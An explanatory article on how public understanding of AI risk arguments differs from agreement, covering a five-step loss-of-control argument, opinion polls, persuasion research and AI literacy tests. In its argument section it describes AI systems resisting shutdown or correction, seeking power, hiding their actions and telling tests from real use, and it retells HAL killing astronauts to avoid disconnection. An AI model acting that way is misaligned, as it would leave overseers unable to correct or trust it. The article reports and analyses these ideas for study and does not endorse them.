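# Public understanding of AI risk arguments: how it differs from agreement, how it is measured, and what produces it

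## What it means to understand an argument about AI risk

Public understanding of AI risk arguments is the degree to which people outside the field can follow the reasoning behind claims that artificial intelligence could do very great harm. Pollsters usually measure whether people worry about AI or agree that it is dangerous, rather than whether they understand the arguments. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the best-known claim in the area contains no reasoning. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, or CAIS statement, is a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", with pandemics and nuclear war as points of comparison. The organisation, a non-profit in San Francisco, released it on 30 May 2023. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google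 DeepMind, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The organisers kept the statement short to make severe concerns easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them.

Suppose a pollster reads a statement about AI risk to two people, Ruth and Owen, and both agree with it. When asked why, Ruth says that developers cannot fully check what a system has learned to aim at, that a system with the wrong aim would have reasons to avoid shutdown, and that the problem gets harder to fix as systems improve. Owen says he once saw a film in which robots took over, and it seemed realistic. Their poll answers are identical, but Ruth understands an argument for the statement and Owen has not shown that he does. If the pollster then asks whether a system that only manages warehouse stock could ever be dangerous, Ruth can use her reasons to work out an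 answer, while Owen has only his memory of the film to draw on.

### Endorsement and comprehension

Owen's answer is an endorsement, which means saying that one agrees with a claim, is concerned about it or supports a policy, whatever the reason. Ruth endorses the statement too, but she also has comprehension, which means she can state an argument's steps, draw conclusions from them, apply them to a new case and say where they could fail.

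Philosophers similarly distinguish understanding from belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes belief as a kind of assent, a "yes" to a proposition, and several philosophers hold that understanding requires abilities beyond assent. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and predict what will happen if one part changes. In an example from the philosopher Alison Hills that is closer to opinion polling, someone accepts on another person's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but has only a dim sense of how that reason supports the conclusion. A person who accepts that AI is dangerous because its goals might be wrong can be in the same position. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, argues that the abilities in question are not unique to understanding, since ordinary knowledge involves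 the same kind, but she reports considerable agreement that understanding why something is so includes constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions.

Either state can occur without the other:

| | Can explain the argument | Cannot explain the argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Agrees** | Ruth, who can give the steps | Owen, who is thinking of a film |
| **Disagrees** | The informed sceptic, who can give the steps and point to the one that fails | Someone who has heard only that robots will rise up, and finds it silly |

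Some people understand an argument about AI risk and still reject it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) lays out the case for danger premise by premise, quotes its supporters' definitions, and then argues that their leading defences fail. A poll that asked only whether the argument is right would group him with people who have never heard it.

Some real people also resemble Owen, including some experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning. He found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, a central concept in the argument, or had only heard of it. At least 40% must have given both answers, unless quite different people answered the two questions. However, only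 about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and he asked them to rate their own familiarity with the term, which doesn't test whether they could follow the idea. Some may know the idea by another name or without a name for it, since 51% agreed that drives toward self-preservation will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems.

Research on evolution shows the difference between understanding and agreement more clearly. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale, found no correlation between saying that one believes in evolution and understanding the basics of the science. Adding the words "According to the theory of evolution" to a standard survey question raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 81%. Many people evidently knew what the theory says but had declined to endorse it. The gap may be a different size for AI, which so far is not tied to religious identity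 as evolution is.

### The loss-of-control argument in five steps

Ruth gave a version of the loss-of-control argument, which holds that capable AI systems may resist correction and pursue aims their makers did not intend. A short form of the argument has five steps.

1. Developers train AI systems; they do not program them line by line. Training adjusts a system until its outputs score well, and developers cannot fully predict or control what behaviours will result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review of the evidence. Critics answer that a trained system is still a tool without goals or drives of its own, which is how 37% of Field's respondents saw future AI.

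2. Training does not guarantee the intended aims. A gap between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intended is called misalignment. It can arise because the training target was a poor stand-in for the real aim: in one experiment, human feedback made systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at being correct. It can also arise because a system draws the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Thorstad replies that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that the moral understanding of language models makes gross errors of this kind much less likely.

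3. Many different aims give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. This is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it a standard formulation in 2012, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Against this, Thorstad points out that an agent may find something useful and still decline to pursue it at others' expense, as most people want money and do not rob banks.

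4. More capable systems are harder to correct. A system that can make long plans, hide what it is doing or tell a test from real use leaves its overseers with less to go on, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. The common rejoinder is that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and 35% of Field's respondents agreed with it.

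5. The harm could be very large. If regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, nobody can repair the damage afterwards, and some experts consider outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible. Sceptics expect humanity to have several separate chances to step in before things go that far.

That last objection is known as the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, takes it seriously but concludes that it is not a compelling reason to discount the risk.

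Thorstad works from a longer version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has six premises and covers the period up to 2070. Carlsmith starts with the claims that powerful, goal-directed systems will become feasible to build and that people will have strong incentives to build them. The five steps assume both claims, so a person could reject the argument by denying either one, without disputing any of the steps.

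Much of the dispute is about degree. Thorstad observes that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would worry about it. The argument for catastrophe requires systems so indifferent to human disempowerment that they would accept it to achieve their goals, and Thorstad thinks the leading arguments do not establish that. Tarsney (2025) takes an intermediate position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but adds that the claim may predict little, because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options brings more power without knowing the agent's goals. The claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. If he is right, step three gets stronger as systems become more capable, so the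 steps are not independent.

The strength of the evidence for the steps is a separate question, and answers to it are easy to misread. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They use the phrase to describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability, so someone who took it to mean "unlikely" would have misunderstood. They covered only systems available up to mid-2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes growing evidence of the relevant capabilities but states that current capabilities are insufficient for a loss of control.

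### Misuse and gradual harm

People can have good reasons to fear AI that are unrelated to these five steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses three categories of risk, which IISD, a sustainable-development institute, summarises as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control is classed as a malfunction. Malicious use covers crime, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons, and systemic risks include damage to the labour market and human autonomy.

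One difference between misuse, loss of control and gradual social harm is who wanted the harmful act. In misuse, the system does what a malicious user wants. In loss of control, it does something no developer or user wanted. Gradual social harm may involve no single harmful act, and it doesn't require a system to resist anyone. Some experts draw these distinctions deliberately. One of Field's respondents wrote that the pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically, and another pointed to slow structural harms such as growing inequality. Either might sign the CAIS statement without relying on steps two to four.

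Sources use "loss of control" in different senses, which can make the argument harder to understand. The Singapore document applies the term both to people passively ceding decisions to AI and to systems actively undermining control measures. Uuk and colleagues assess only the second kind, and only where no human intended it. The five steps describe that narrower case.

### Four levels of comprehension

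Understanding comes in degrees, which include being able to recall a claim, explain it in one's own words, apply it to a new case, and criticise it. Step three of the argument illustrates these degrees well because its slogan is easy to memorise.

A person at the level of recall can correctly state that instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with different goals would seek some of the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Someone who had memorized that definition without understanding it could say the same.

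An explanation in the person's own words connects the system's goal to the means of achieving it: "Whatever job you give the system, it can't finish the job once it's off. So staying on becomes part of the job, even though nobody asked for that and the machine isn't scared of anything." The word "so" marks staying on as a consequence of having a job to finish, and the ending shows that the person isn't relying on the fear or malice that a film villain would need.

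Testing transfer requires a question about a case that the material did not mention. For example, an AI agent keeps a warehouse's stock at a set level, and managers plan to replace it on Friday with a version that has a different target. What does step three predict, and would the prediction change if the agent's only task were one delivery on Thursday? A good answer would be, "It has a reason to delay the replacement, because the new version won't keep the stock at the same level. If its only task is the Thursday delivery, it doesn't have that reason, because the task will be over by Friday." The second half is harder because the person must change one element and work out what else changes, as the mechanic does with an engine. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* makes the same point about the coffee example, in which survival helps the machine only until the coffee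 arrives, while broader goals create reasons that last much longer.

Criticism means finding where the step could fail. A sample answer, borrowed from Thorstad, is "You've shown that power would be useful to it, but not that it would take power no matter who gets hurt. I'd find money useful, but I don't rob banks, because I care about other things as well." Both supporters and opponents of the argument can reach this level. Ruth might accept the point about banks but reply that step two gives her reason to doubt that training instils such scruples. Thorstad would cite the moral understanding that language models already display. They would still disagree, but each could explain the other's argument.

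Feeling that one understands an argument is different from understanding it at any of the four levels. The philosopher Henk de Regt, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

### Two basic study designs

Researchers mostly use one of two designs to study how a message affects people. A pre-post study asks the same people the same questions before and after the message. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll by the research group AI Impacts, asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed them one argument, and asked again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. Such shifts are hard to interpret on their own, since people may guess what the researcher hopes for or answer less carefully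 the second time. As a check, the poll included a "control" among its eleven arguments, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Overall, its results looked much like those of the real arguments. The second design, a randomised experiment, assigns people by chance to different messages, or to none, and compares the groups. Field combined the two designs. He took ratings before and after a reading, and randomly assigned each participant either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but too little for him to attribute the rise to the readings. Both studies measured endorsement. AI Impacts also asked people "Do you understand this argument?", but did not test whether they did.

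## How people come to agree without understanding

The national polls of autumn 2026 mostly asked Americans how worried they were about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The combined 73% measures agreement, and the question's wording makes it easy to agree. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can truthfully say they are "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen. Ruth and Owen would both be in the 73%. In another American poll that month, about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). That figure also doesn't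 show how respondents expect it to happen.

Quinnipiac got closer to people's reasons by asking where the harm would come from. In response, 52% said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. So at least 40% of adults were concerned about human survival but didn't name autonomous agents as their greater worry. Many of them may have had misuse in mind. The answers still don't show why the 33% chose autonomous agents. Ruth would choose them because of her argument, and Owen because the robots in his film were autonomous.

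The same opinions can look quite different in a poll that doesn't make people choose between them. Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worry that people will use the models to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Both worries could get majority support only because respondents didn't have to pick one. A journalist could therefore accurately report, in the same month, either that most Americans fear AI acting on its own or that only a third fear it most.

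The choice of answers also affects survey results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys with random samples. The Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, which 37% of people chose, while 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac had asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm and 34% said good. The negative share is about the same in both surveys, but the positive share is almost four times as large in Quinnipiac's. The two questions also differ in substance, so the middle answer may not explain the whole gap. Roser's conclusion that more Americans are negative than positive however pollsters ask is good evidence that the mood is real, but the surveys he compared measured how people feel about AI, not why.

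### The reasons people give

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, first found that 59% of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement and 26% disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, it then asked 1,101 new respondents whether they agreed and had them briefly explain their answer. It recruited them through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid studies. Two researchers sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and a single comment could count towards several.

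| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | How it bears on the loss-of-control argument |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Disputes none of the five steps |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Rejects the conclusion, often without a reason |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Concerns timing; the argument is about more capable systems |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% | Disputes step one or step four |
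| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | Disputes none of the five steps |
| AI is not capable of harm | 5.0% | Often disputes step three, because AI has no feelings |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | Concerns why other people believe it |

Most of these people mentioned no part of the argument, so they can't have rejected it because they found a flaw in it. Those who did discuss how AI works were often answering a different argument. One thought AI had no reason to take over because it doesn't experience emotion, but step three requires only that a system have a job to finish. Another wrote that AI would do only what people had programmed it to do, which contradicts step one. A third admitted to not fully understanding AI and asked why someone couldn't just shut the computer off, a fair question that experts also raise.

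Some people seem to have disagreed more with the statement's comparison than with the concern behind it. Many objected that AI was not as serious as nuclear war or a pandemic, and Rethink Priorities notes that they might still support action to reduce the risk. Younger respondents were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43% against 28%), and many of these comments mentioned climate change. Disagreement with a one-sentence claim can therefore be as poor a guide to people's understanding as agreement is.

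The researchers did not code the comments of people who agreed, though these would have been more useful for studying agreement without understanding. They describe those comments as generally less informative, since many people just repeated that AI was a risk. One wrote, "It has a lot of risk potential, so it should be taken seriously." We would expect such answers if many people agreed without understanding, but they are weak evidence of it, because the survey asked for a brief explanation and even someone who understood the argument might not type out every step for a small payment. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know the true causes of their opinions and may make up reasons afterwards.

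### What people think a chatbot does

Another approach tests whether people know the facts the argument starts from, such as the point about training in step one. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults how chatbots work. Mishra (2026) analysed their data in *How do people think AI works?* and found that 39% knew that AI systems learn to write from huge amounts of text. One third of respondents thought programmers had written rules for how to write, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. To someone who believes programmers wrote the rules, a system with unintended aims must sound like a programmer's mistake, and the obvious remedy is to find and change the bad rule.

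People did worse on the question of what a chatbot does when it answers. Only 28% chose the correct option, that it guesses which words should come next, and random guessing among the four options would have produced 25%. The most common choice, at 45%, was that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% chose a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background was writing. Regular users did no better, with 27% correct. Marking the database answer wrong is a little harsh, since many chatbots can now search the web before they reply, but a search does not supply the wording of the answer.

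These questions measure knowledge of how chatbots work, not comprehension of an argument about risk. A person could know all about next-word prediction without ever having heard why a system might resist shutdown, or could follow Ruth's reasoning about goals with only a vague idea of how chatbots produce text. But a person who thinks programmers write the rules will find step two hard to accept or even understand.

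One of the questions may have tested vocabulary more than knowledge. Asked what it means for AI to hallucinate, 51% knew it means that AI makes things up, 21% thought it creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it gets overwhelmed by too many questions. Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up, but someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a book title knows this even if they don't know the word for it.

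### Experts who do not know the terms

The same problem affects the best-known finding in Field's survey of 111 experts, of whom about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. In his results section, Field reports that 21% knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. His abstract misleadingly describes this as the share who had heard of it, and contrasts it with the large majority who wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks. Another 63% were unfamiliar with the concept, and the remaining 16% or so must have known a little about it. At least 37% had therefore heard of it. The share could be much higher, because many of the 63% may have heard the name, and Field does not count them separately.

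Someone who doesn't know a term may still know the idea. Field also asked about standard machine learning terms, and 43% of respondents were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", the textbook name for choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data. Most people in machine learning do roughly this when they train a model, so some of the 43% have probably done it many times. Respondents could likewise understand that a machine has to stay on to finish its job without knowing the term for that idea.

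However, the 51% who agreed with Field's statement that self-preservation drives will "spontaneously emerge" in advanced AI did not necessarily understand instrumental convergence, which doesn't require anything like a survival instinct. Someone who assumes that anything intelligent must want to live would agree with the statement without understanding the idea. To find out who understands it, a researcher would need to describe a case such as the warehouse agent, without using the term, and ask what the agent has reason to do.

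Unfamiliarity went together with scepticism in the survey, though not strongly. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. People who knew instrumental convergence were also less likely to expect that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own (29% against 41%). Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read that literature. The safety researchers in his sample know the terms because of their jobs, and they were also far less likely than the academics to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation between knowing about instrumental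 convergence and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

### Agreeing by default

Some people agree with a survey statement mainly because someone has put it in front of them. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. Agreeing is polite and takes less effort than looking for an objection, especially when a person has no settled view. In the 1970s, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser gave opposite statements to two random groups of Americans. One group read that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and the other read the reverse. About six in ten agreed with the first statement, and nearly as many agreed with the second.

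Rethink Priorities asked people to agree or disagree with the CAIS statement, so its 59% probably includes some agreement of this kind. People can agree in this way without understanding or even considering an argument. Field's survey comes close to testing for this on AI risk, because he included statements that lean in both directions. In his survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must have agreed with both, assuming that nearly everyone answered both questions. Some of these people may have had a considered view, since a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention. A proper test would follow Schuman and Presser and give exactly opposite statements about AI to separate groups.

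Polls that use other formats also find plenty of concern, so acquiescence can't explain all of it. Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were, without giving them a statement to agree with. In Russia, an online poll of 1,800 adults in early November 2026 asked whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated, so respondents couldn't simply agree. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% chose "definitely justified", 41% "rather justified" and 31% one of the two "exaggerated" answers. It says "over 60%" considered the fears justified, although its figures add up to 59%. That share was 68% among people over 60 and 49% among those under 30. A balanced question removes an incentive to agree, but respondents can still choose "justified" for any reason.

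### Relying on who says it

People also accept claims because of who makes them. In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed a model in which persuasion can take two routes. On the central route, a person judges how good the arguments are. On the peripheral route, the person relies on something simpler, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of people who agree. Which route people take depends on whether they are motivated and able to think about the message.

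Petty and Cacioppo tested this with Rachel Goldman in an experiment published in 1981. College students heard a proposal that all students should have to pass a large exam before graduating. The researchers varied three things at random. Some students heard that the exam might start the next year, and others that it might start in ten years, after they had left. Some heard strong arguments and others weak ones. The proposal came from either a high school class or a commission under a Princeton professor. The quality of the arguments made the bigger difference among students who might have to take the exam, while the source made the bigger difference among those who would never have to take it.

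People may not think hard about the threat of extinction, even though it would affect them personally, because many don't expect it soon and few can judge for themselves whether training gives a system the aims its developers intended. The CAIS statement also gives them very little to judge apart from its list of famous signatories. Anyone who finds the statement convincing on first reading has probably relied on those names or on something they already believed.

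Warnings from prominent people reach the public. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The same article mentions a scientist at the AI company Anthropic who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Readers could repeat that number and the scientist's job title to a pollster without knowing how he arrived at the estimate.

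But a Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so deference to those leaders can't fully explain why people agree. People may find a warning more credible when it goes against the speaker's business interests, or they may trust independent scientists more than executives. They may also have been worried before any of them spoke. The polls don't show which explanation is right. To test the effect of the source, a researcher would have to show randomly assigned groups the same warning about AI attributed to different sources, as Petty and his colleagues did with the exam proposal. For AI risk, the source's role is therefore inferred from research on other subjects.

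Relying on experts can be sensible. Most people who accept that a bridge is safe have taken an engineer's word for it. The psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson argued in 1999 that the two routes to persuasion are one process, in which a speaker's expertise is another piece of evidence. But experts disagree about AI risk, so a person who relies on them needs some grounds for choosing which ones to believe.

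### Images from fiction

Owen's agreement came from a film. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, also brought up a film when a reporter interviewed him for a story about an AP-NORC poll. About eight in ten Americans in the poll considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that Theusch described "Terminator" as a film in which robots came back and killed everybody, and added, "People relate to that." He saw that the film shaped other people's fears, but his own main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

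Films give people a vivid picture of the outcome, but often a wrong account of the cause. One of Field's experts said the top misconception was that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". If a film's robots are conscious and hate people, a viewer who doubts that machines can hate has a reason to dismiss the whole subject. Films may therefore produce disagreement without understanding as easily as agreement. But fiction can also get the reasoning right. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, because it regards disconnection as a danger to the mission. That reasoning is close to step three, and a viewer who remembered it would have the beginnings of an argument.

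There is little evidence that films cause people to agree with claims about AI risk. In the comments Rethink Priorities coded, only about ten people mentioned science fiction. All of them disagreed with the CAIS statement, and they typically used science fiction to dismiss the concern or to explain why others were worried. Interviews and comments like these show that people connect AI with films, but can't show how many people worry only because of films.

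Everyday language may also give people a misleading picture of AI. CNTI, an organisation that studies news and technology, interviewed people in the United States and India for *Where Information Comes From* and found that they had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots produce answers. They fell back on human words such as "thinking" and "reading". Such words make it easier to imagine a machine with human motives, but they are hard to avoid, and using them doesn't prove that a person is confused. In the Searchlight survey, for example, the correct answers were that AI "read" huge amounts of text and was "guessing" the next words.

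### The illusion of explanatory depth

People may also believe they understand an argument when they don't. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this tendency the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they understand how something works until they are asked to explain it.

In their first experiment, Rozenblit and Keil taught a small group of graduate students to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow and deep knowledge of a device. The students then rated how well they understood a long list of things, including zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They wrote the fullest step-by-step explanations they could of how a few of these worked, and rated themselves again. Next, they answered a question that required real knowledge of the mechanism, such as how to pick a lock, and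 gave another rating. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and rated both how much they had known at the start and how much they knew now.

The ratings fell after the students tried to explain the devices, and they stayed below the starting level after the test question. They rose again when the students rated their understanding after reading the expert's explanation, so the students had not just become more modest about everything. Rozenblit and Keil found the same pattern with other students and with natural phenomena such as the tides. They found a smaller drop for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and none for procedures, such as baking biscuits, or for the plots of films. People seem especially overconfident about how things work. Rozenblit and Keil suggest this is partly because people rarely have to give full explanations, and partly because they mistake what they can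 see of a device for knowledge in their heads.

People probably have the same illusion about the loss-of-control argument, since it also explains how one thing leads to another, but this is an inference from studies of things like toilets and tides. The Searchlight survey found that regular users know no more than other people about how a chatbot answers, but it couldn't detect an illusion because it didn't ask people how well they thought they understood this. Rozenblit and Keil found more overconfidence about devices with many visible parts relative to hidden ones. Almost everything in a chatbot is hidden, so people might be more modest about their understanding of AI than of zips, though a chatbot's fluent conversation might have the opposite effect. Researchers could easily adapt the experiment by asking people to rate their understanding of how AI could escape human control, write out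 the steps, and rate themselves again. Psychologists have already used a similar exercise to test whether explaining a policy makes people's opinions of it more moderate, with mixed results.

The finding about film plots suggests how two of these mechanisms might work together. Owen is probably right that he knows his film well, and could tell the pollster who built the robots, when they rebelled and how it ended. If he mistakes that for knowledge of how real AI systems could become dangerous, he will feel that he understands the risk, and an ordinary poll would give him no reason to doubt it.

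## How understanding is measured

People who give the same answer in a poll may differ in how well they understand the arguments, so researchers have to ask something else to measure understanding. Methods range from a single question about how well people think they understand to a retest weeks later. The harder methods usually reveal more, but they take more work to score and leave more room for the scorer's own views to affect the result.

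### Self-rated understanding

The simplest method is to ask people how well they understand. AI Impacts did this with a yes-or-no question, and Rozenblit and Keil used a seven-point scale. Jones reviewed 39 studies of how universities measure students' AI literacy and found that most used self-reports and few used objective tests. In a typical questionnaire, people rate their abilities from 0 to 10, and the researcher averages the ratings.

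Self-ratings are a very poor guide to how people do on a test. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies in which people both rated themselves on a questionnaire and took a test with right and wrong answers. The correlations were 0.21, 0.04 and 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The pooled correlation was 0.055, so self-ratings accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same questionnaire, and the statistics reported for the largest are not quite consistent with each other. But a study of 288 teachers by Zhang and colleagues, which Verí also covers, used a different questionnaire and test, and the correlations between their separate parts were also low, at 0.07 to 0.24. All these studies measured general knowledge of AI, so self-ratings could be a better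 or worse guide to how well people understand a risk argument.

Self-ratings can also make the worse of two explanations look better. A good explanation of the loss-of-control argument may show readers how much they had been missing, and some will then rate their understanding lower than before. A slick video may leave viewers feeling well informed without teaching them any of the argument's steps. Self-ratings are still worth collecting alongside a test, because comparing the two shows who is overconfident.

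### Multiple choice

A multiple-choice question offers several answers and counts one as right. Thousands of people can answer it online and a computer can score it. However, it shows only that a person can recognise the right answer, and some people will find it by luck. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* corrected for luck when it used the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test, or GLAT, which has 20 questions with four options each. The usual formula for such a correction is:

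corrected score = R − W / (C − 1)

Test scores can be corrected for guessing with the formula R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options per question. On a test of 20 questions with four options each, someone who guesses every answer will get about 5 right and 15 wrong, for a corrected score of 5 − 15/3 = 0. Someone who knows 12 answers and guesses the other 8 will get about 14 right and 6 wrong, for a corrected score of 12.

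The formula for correcting for guessing assumes that people who don't know the answer choose at random, but often they don't. In the Searchlight survey, 28% of people chose the correct answer, that a chatbot guesses which words come next. Correcting for guessing among four options reduces the estimated share who knew this to 4%. But 45% chose the wrong answer about a database, far more than random guessing would produce, so many had a definite wrong belief. Fewer people probably got the right answer by luck than the formula assumes.

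People can also get a question right by picking the answer that sounds most responsible. According to *GLAT* (2024), the test's developers based the wrong options on common misconceptions and logical errors. Yet one question is about what to do with an AI summary of a research paper, and one option is to check it against the original. A cautious person would choose that without knowing anything about AI. In a test on AI risk, people could pick the most alarming option in the same way.

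### Separating knowledge from belief

Some questions that seem to test knowledge are mostly a measure of which group a person belongs to. In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, Kahan showed this by giving about 2,000 Americans a test of general science comprehension and asking them whether it was true or false that human beings developed from earlier species of animals. Among people with average comprehension, about 80% of the less religious and 30% of the more religious could be expected to answer "true". Religious people who understood science better were no more likely to answer correctly. Even at the 99th percentile of comprehension, a religious person had only a 23% chance of doing so. The gap between the two groups disappeared when the statement began with "According to the theory of evolution".

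Kahan then built a test of climate knowledge on the same principle and began most of its questions with "Climate scientists believe". He also balanced the questions so that nobody could do well just by being worried or unworried. For example, scientists expect global warming to flood many coastal regions, but they don't expect it to increase the risk of skin cancer. Someone who knows nothing about the subject will tend to call both claims true if they are worried about warming, and both false if they aren't.

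Most people got the questions right when the correct answer confirmed a danger and wrong when it denied one. Fewer than one in ten people with an average score knew that melting the North Pole ice cap, which is already floating, would not raise sea levels. People who believed that humans are causing global warming scored no better than people who didn't. If Kahan had asked only about real dangers, he would have concluded that the public understood climate science quite well. Owen would likewise score high on a test of AI risk if all the correct answers were alarming.

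The words "AI experts believe" would not work as well, because the experts disagree. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that they have reached no consensus on how likely loss of control is. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because the harm could be so severe. A better opening is "According to the argument". It lets sceptics answer correctly without conceding anything, and it suits statements like these:

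- According to the argument, a system could have a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. (True)
- According to the argument, a system must become conscious before it has a reason to avoid shutdown. (False)
- Most AI experts agree that AI will probably escape human control. (False)

Someone who answers "true" to anything frightening would get only the first one right. But with this wording, a person can answer correctly by reporting what an argument says, without seeing why anyone would find it convincing.

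### What AI literacy tests cover

A systematic review that Verí uses as a baseline found 16 AI literacy scales by the middle of 2024, of which 13 were self-ratings and three were tests of performance. Researchers have since added several objective tests. The main ones from 2023 to 2026 are:

| Test | Format | People tested | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILIT (2023) | 30 multiple-choice questions and a sorting task | University students | General AI literacy |
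| Chiu and colleagues' test (2024) | 25 multiple-choice questions | Secondary school pupils in Hong Kong | A school AI curriculum |
| GLAT (2024) | 20 multiple-choice questions | University students | Understanding, using and evaluating generative AI; ethics |
| SAIL4ALL (2025) | True-or-false or rating-scale answers | Adults | What AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it |
| AICOS (2025), with a short form (2026) | 51 multiple-choice questions, or 12 | German-speaking adults | Understanding, applying, detecting and creating AI; ethics; generative AI |
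| Klein-Avraham and colleagues' scale (2026) | 26 questions | Adults in Israel | Technology, users and society, including how to judge what AI produces |

None of these tests lists misalignment or loss of control among its subjects, though individual questions may touch on related issues. For example, *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Markus, Carolus and Wienrich, 2025) includes safety in its definition of the ethics category in AICOS. The researchers assembled 282 questions, many from earlier tests and online courses, and cut them to 51. They sorted the questions using existing models of AI literacy, which centre on everyday skills such as using and recognising AI.

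GLAT came closest to including a question on misalignment. A draft included a question on why "model alignment" is important, but the developers dropped it and four others when they shortened the test to 20 questions. The alignment question had two defensible answers. One, presumably the intended answer, was that alignment makes AI systems safer and a better reflection of human values. The other was that it brings a model's responses closer to what users ask for.

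Another GLAT question tests endorsement instead of knowledge. It asks whether society should restrict what generative AI produces, with two reasons for "yes" and two for "no" as the options. One "no" option is that users should be free to access all generated content. People can hold that view and still understand AI well. Whichever option is scored as correct, people who disagree with that policy position lose a point.

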